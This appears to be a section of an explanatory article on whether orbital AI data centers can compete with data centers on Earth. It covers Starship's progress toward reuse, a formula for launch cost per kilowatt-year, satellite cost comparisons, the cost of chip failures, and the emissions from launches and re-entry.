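SpaceX intends to catch both stages of Starship with mechanical arms on the launch tower and reuse them. Starship's first 13 test flights were suborbital. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and circled Earth nearly twice, according to *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026). One engine on each stage shut down early, and the flight was shorter than planned, but Starship released working Starlink satellites.

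The next flight, in November, was a larger step toward reuse. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that the tower caught the upper stage for the first time, after about 22 and a half hours. Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) reports that the lower stage came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. SpaceX has caught the lower stage on three earlier flights and reflown it twice, but has yet to turn either stage around quickly.

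Starship had flown only four times in 2026 by early December, far short of 180 a year, and its 16th flight won't change that. SpaceX expects to launch that flight in December with two new vehicles (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*). SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets about 165 times in 2025, so such a rate is conceivable for a mature rocket, but Forethought notes that US regulators' site approvals currently limit Starship to 145 launches a year.

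SpaceX's own target is much higher. Wall reports that it aims for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, partly to launch the million AI satellites it plans. SpaceX's *STARMIND* describes a satellite with 120 kilowatts of average computing power, more than 100 times the prototype's total. SpaceX plans to deploy thousands of them "as soon as late 2027", slightly earlier than the 2028 date NPR found in a company filing. If SpaceX succeeds, Google will have cheaper rockets to launch on, but SpaceX will also be a very large competitor.

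### Launch cost as a power bill

To judge whether $200 is low enough, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the cost of launching solar power with the cost of buying electricity on Earth. They spread a satellite's launch cost over the power it supplies and the years it lasts:

C = pm / (PL)

Here p is the launch price per kilogram, m is the satellite's mass, P is its solar power in kilowatts, and L is its lifetime in years. The result is the cost of supplying one kilowatt for a year, in dollars per kilowatt-year. The table applies the formula to four types of communications satellite, using the researchers' estimates of solar power for the two Starlink designs.

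| Satellite | Mass | Solar power | Lifetime | Launch cost per kW-year at $3,600/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 kg | 28 kW | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 kg | 7 kW | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 150 kg | 0.8 kW | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 860 kg | 2 kW | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |

US data centers pay about $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt-year for electricity, including power for cooling and other overhead. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs for both Starlink designs fall within that range, while those for the other two are more than twice its upper end. A satellite therefore has to be light for its power as well as cheap to launch. SpaceX gives a figure of 70 kilowatts per ton for its planned AI satellite, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, spread over five years, launching it would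 cost about $570 per kilowatt-year, but the satellite hasn't flown.

The prototype produces about 1 kilowatt and should last a year, so at $3,600 per kilogram, every 100 kilograms of its undisclosed mass adds $360,000 per kilowatt-year to the launch cost. To match the v2 mini's mass per kilowatt, the whole satellite would have to weigh about 20 kilograms, which is implausible for something the size of a refrigerator. Google built the prototype to produce data about its chips and had little reason to minimize its mass per kilowatt.

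### What the power bill leaves out

The comparison is between the cost of launch and the cost of electricity. It omits the cost of building the satellite, which has no equivalent in an electricity bill. Google's researchers say it isn't a full economic analysis. They leave out the chips because both kinds of data center need them, and the data center's building because it is separate from power. Leaving out the chips is reasonable only if they last as long in orbit as on the ground.

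Wang and colleagues also count the cost of building the satellites. They estimate that a competitive operator could spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on construction if the spacecraft weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, about twice the v2 mini's ratio. For a 575-kilogram satellite, that is about $144,000 to $575,000.

Forethought compares more of the costs. The table gives its estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years. Each estimate includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware.

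| Type of data center | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar panels and gas generators | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion |

On these figures, orbit becomes competitive at around $100 per kilogram, half of Google's threshold. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers can make the hardware 17 and 54 percent lighter. Even the cheapest case saves only about a fifth compared with a grid-connected data center, because computing hardware makes up most of the cost both in orbit and on the ground. Delays in connecting to the grid could still make orbit attractive at a higher price. Forethought reports waits of up to five years in many parts of the US, although some companies avoid them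 by generating their own power.

The difficulty of repair is a serious objection, and Lucia's warning about the cost of upkeep applies even more to thousands of satellites than to one. Google's researchers propose carrying spare chips. Forethought estimates the cost of that approach using the failure rate of a large cluster of Nvidia chips on Earth, about 9 percent a year. At that rate, 38 percent of the chips would have failed after five years, leaving their panels and radiators underused in orbit. Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips, and its totals already include this. The real failure rate in orbit could be higher because of radiation and temperature swings, or lower because there is no dust or humidity. The prototype has too few TPUs to measure it, since even at 9 percent a year there is a 69 percent chance that all four would survive a year.

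Launches and re-entries also pollute. Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* reports two conflicting estimates. Starcloud expects a solar-powered data center in orbit to produce a tenth of the carbon emissions of one on Earth that runs on natural gas, which is a particularly dirty comparison. Researchers at Saarland University in Germany, who counted emissions from rocket stages and satellites that burn up in the atmosphere, calculated that an orbital data center could produce about ten times the emissions of one on Earth. Andreas Schmidt, one of the researchers, says re-entry causes most of the extra emissions and forms pollutants that can damage the ozone layer.

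A fully reusable Starship would remove part of this problem because its upper stage would return intact, but the satellites would still burn up. One gigawatt of satellites with the same mass per kilowatt as the v2 mini would weigh about 20,500 tonnes, and replacing them every five years would send about 4,100 tonnes a year back into the atmosphere. Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina, also worries about falling debris and about very large orbiting structures, which could interfere with twilight searches for near-Earth asteroids. Google's separate satellites would be much smaller than the kilometers-wide panels that concern her most, but a large system would need many of them.

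Beals told NPR that the project would be of little use if computing in orbit were "always going to be too expensive to be practical". He doesn't expect orbital computing to become cheaper than computing on Earth within five years. Forethought was somewhat more optimistic in May 2026, estimating that orbital data centers could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship's development stayed on track, but probably wouldn't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. In its fastest scenario, Starship starts deploying the new Starlink satellites in 2026, which it has since done, and SpaceX achieves rapid reuse of both stages by 2027.
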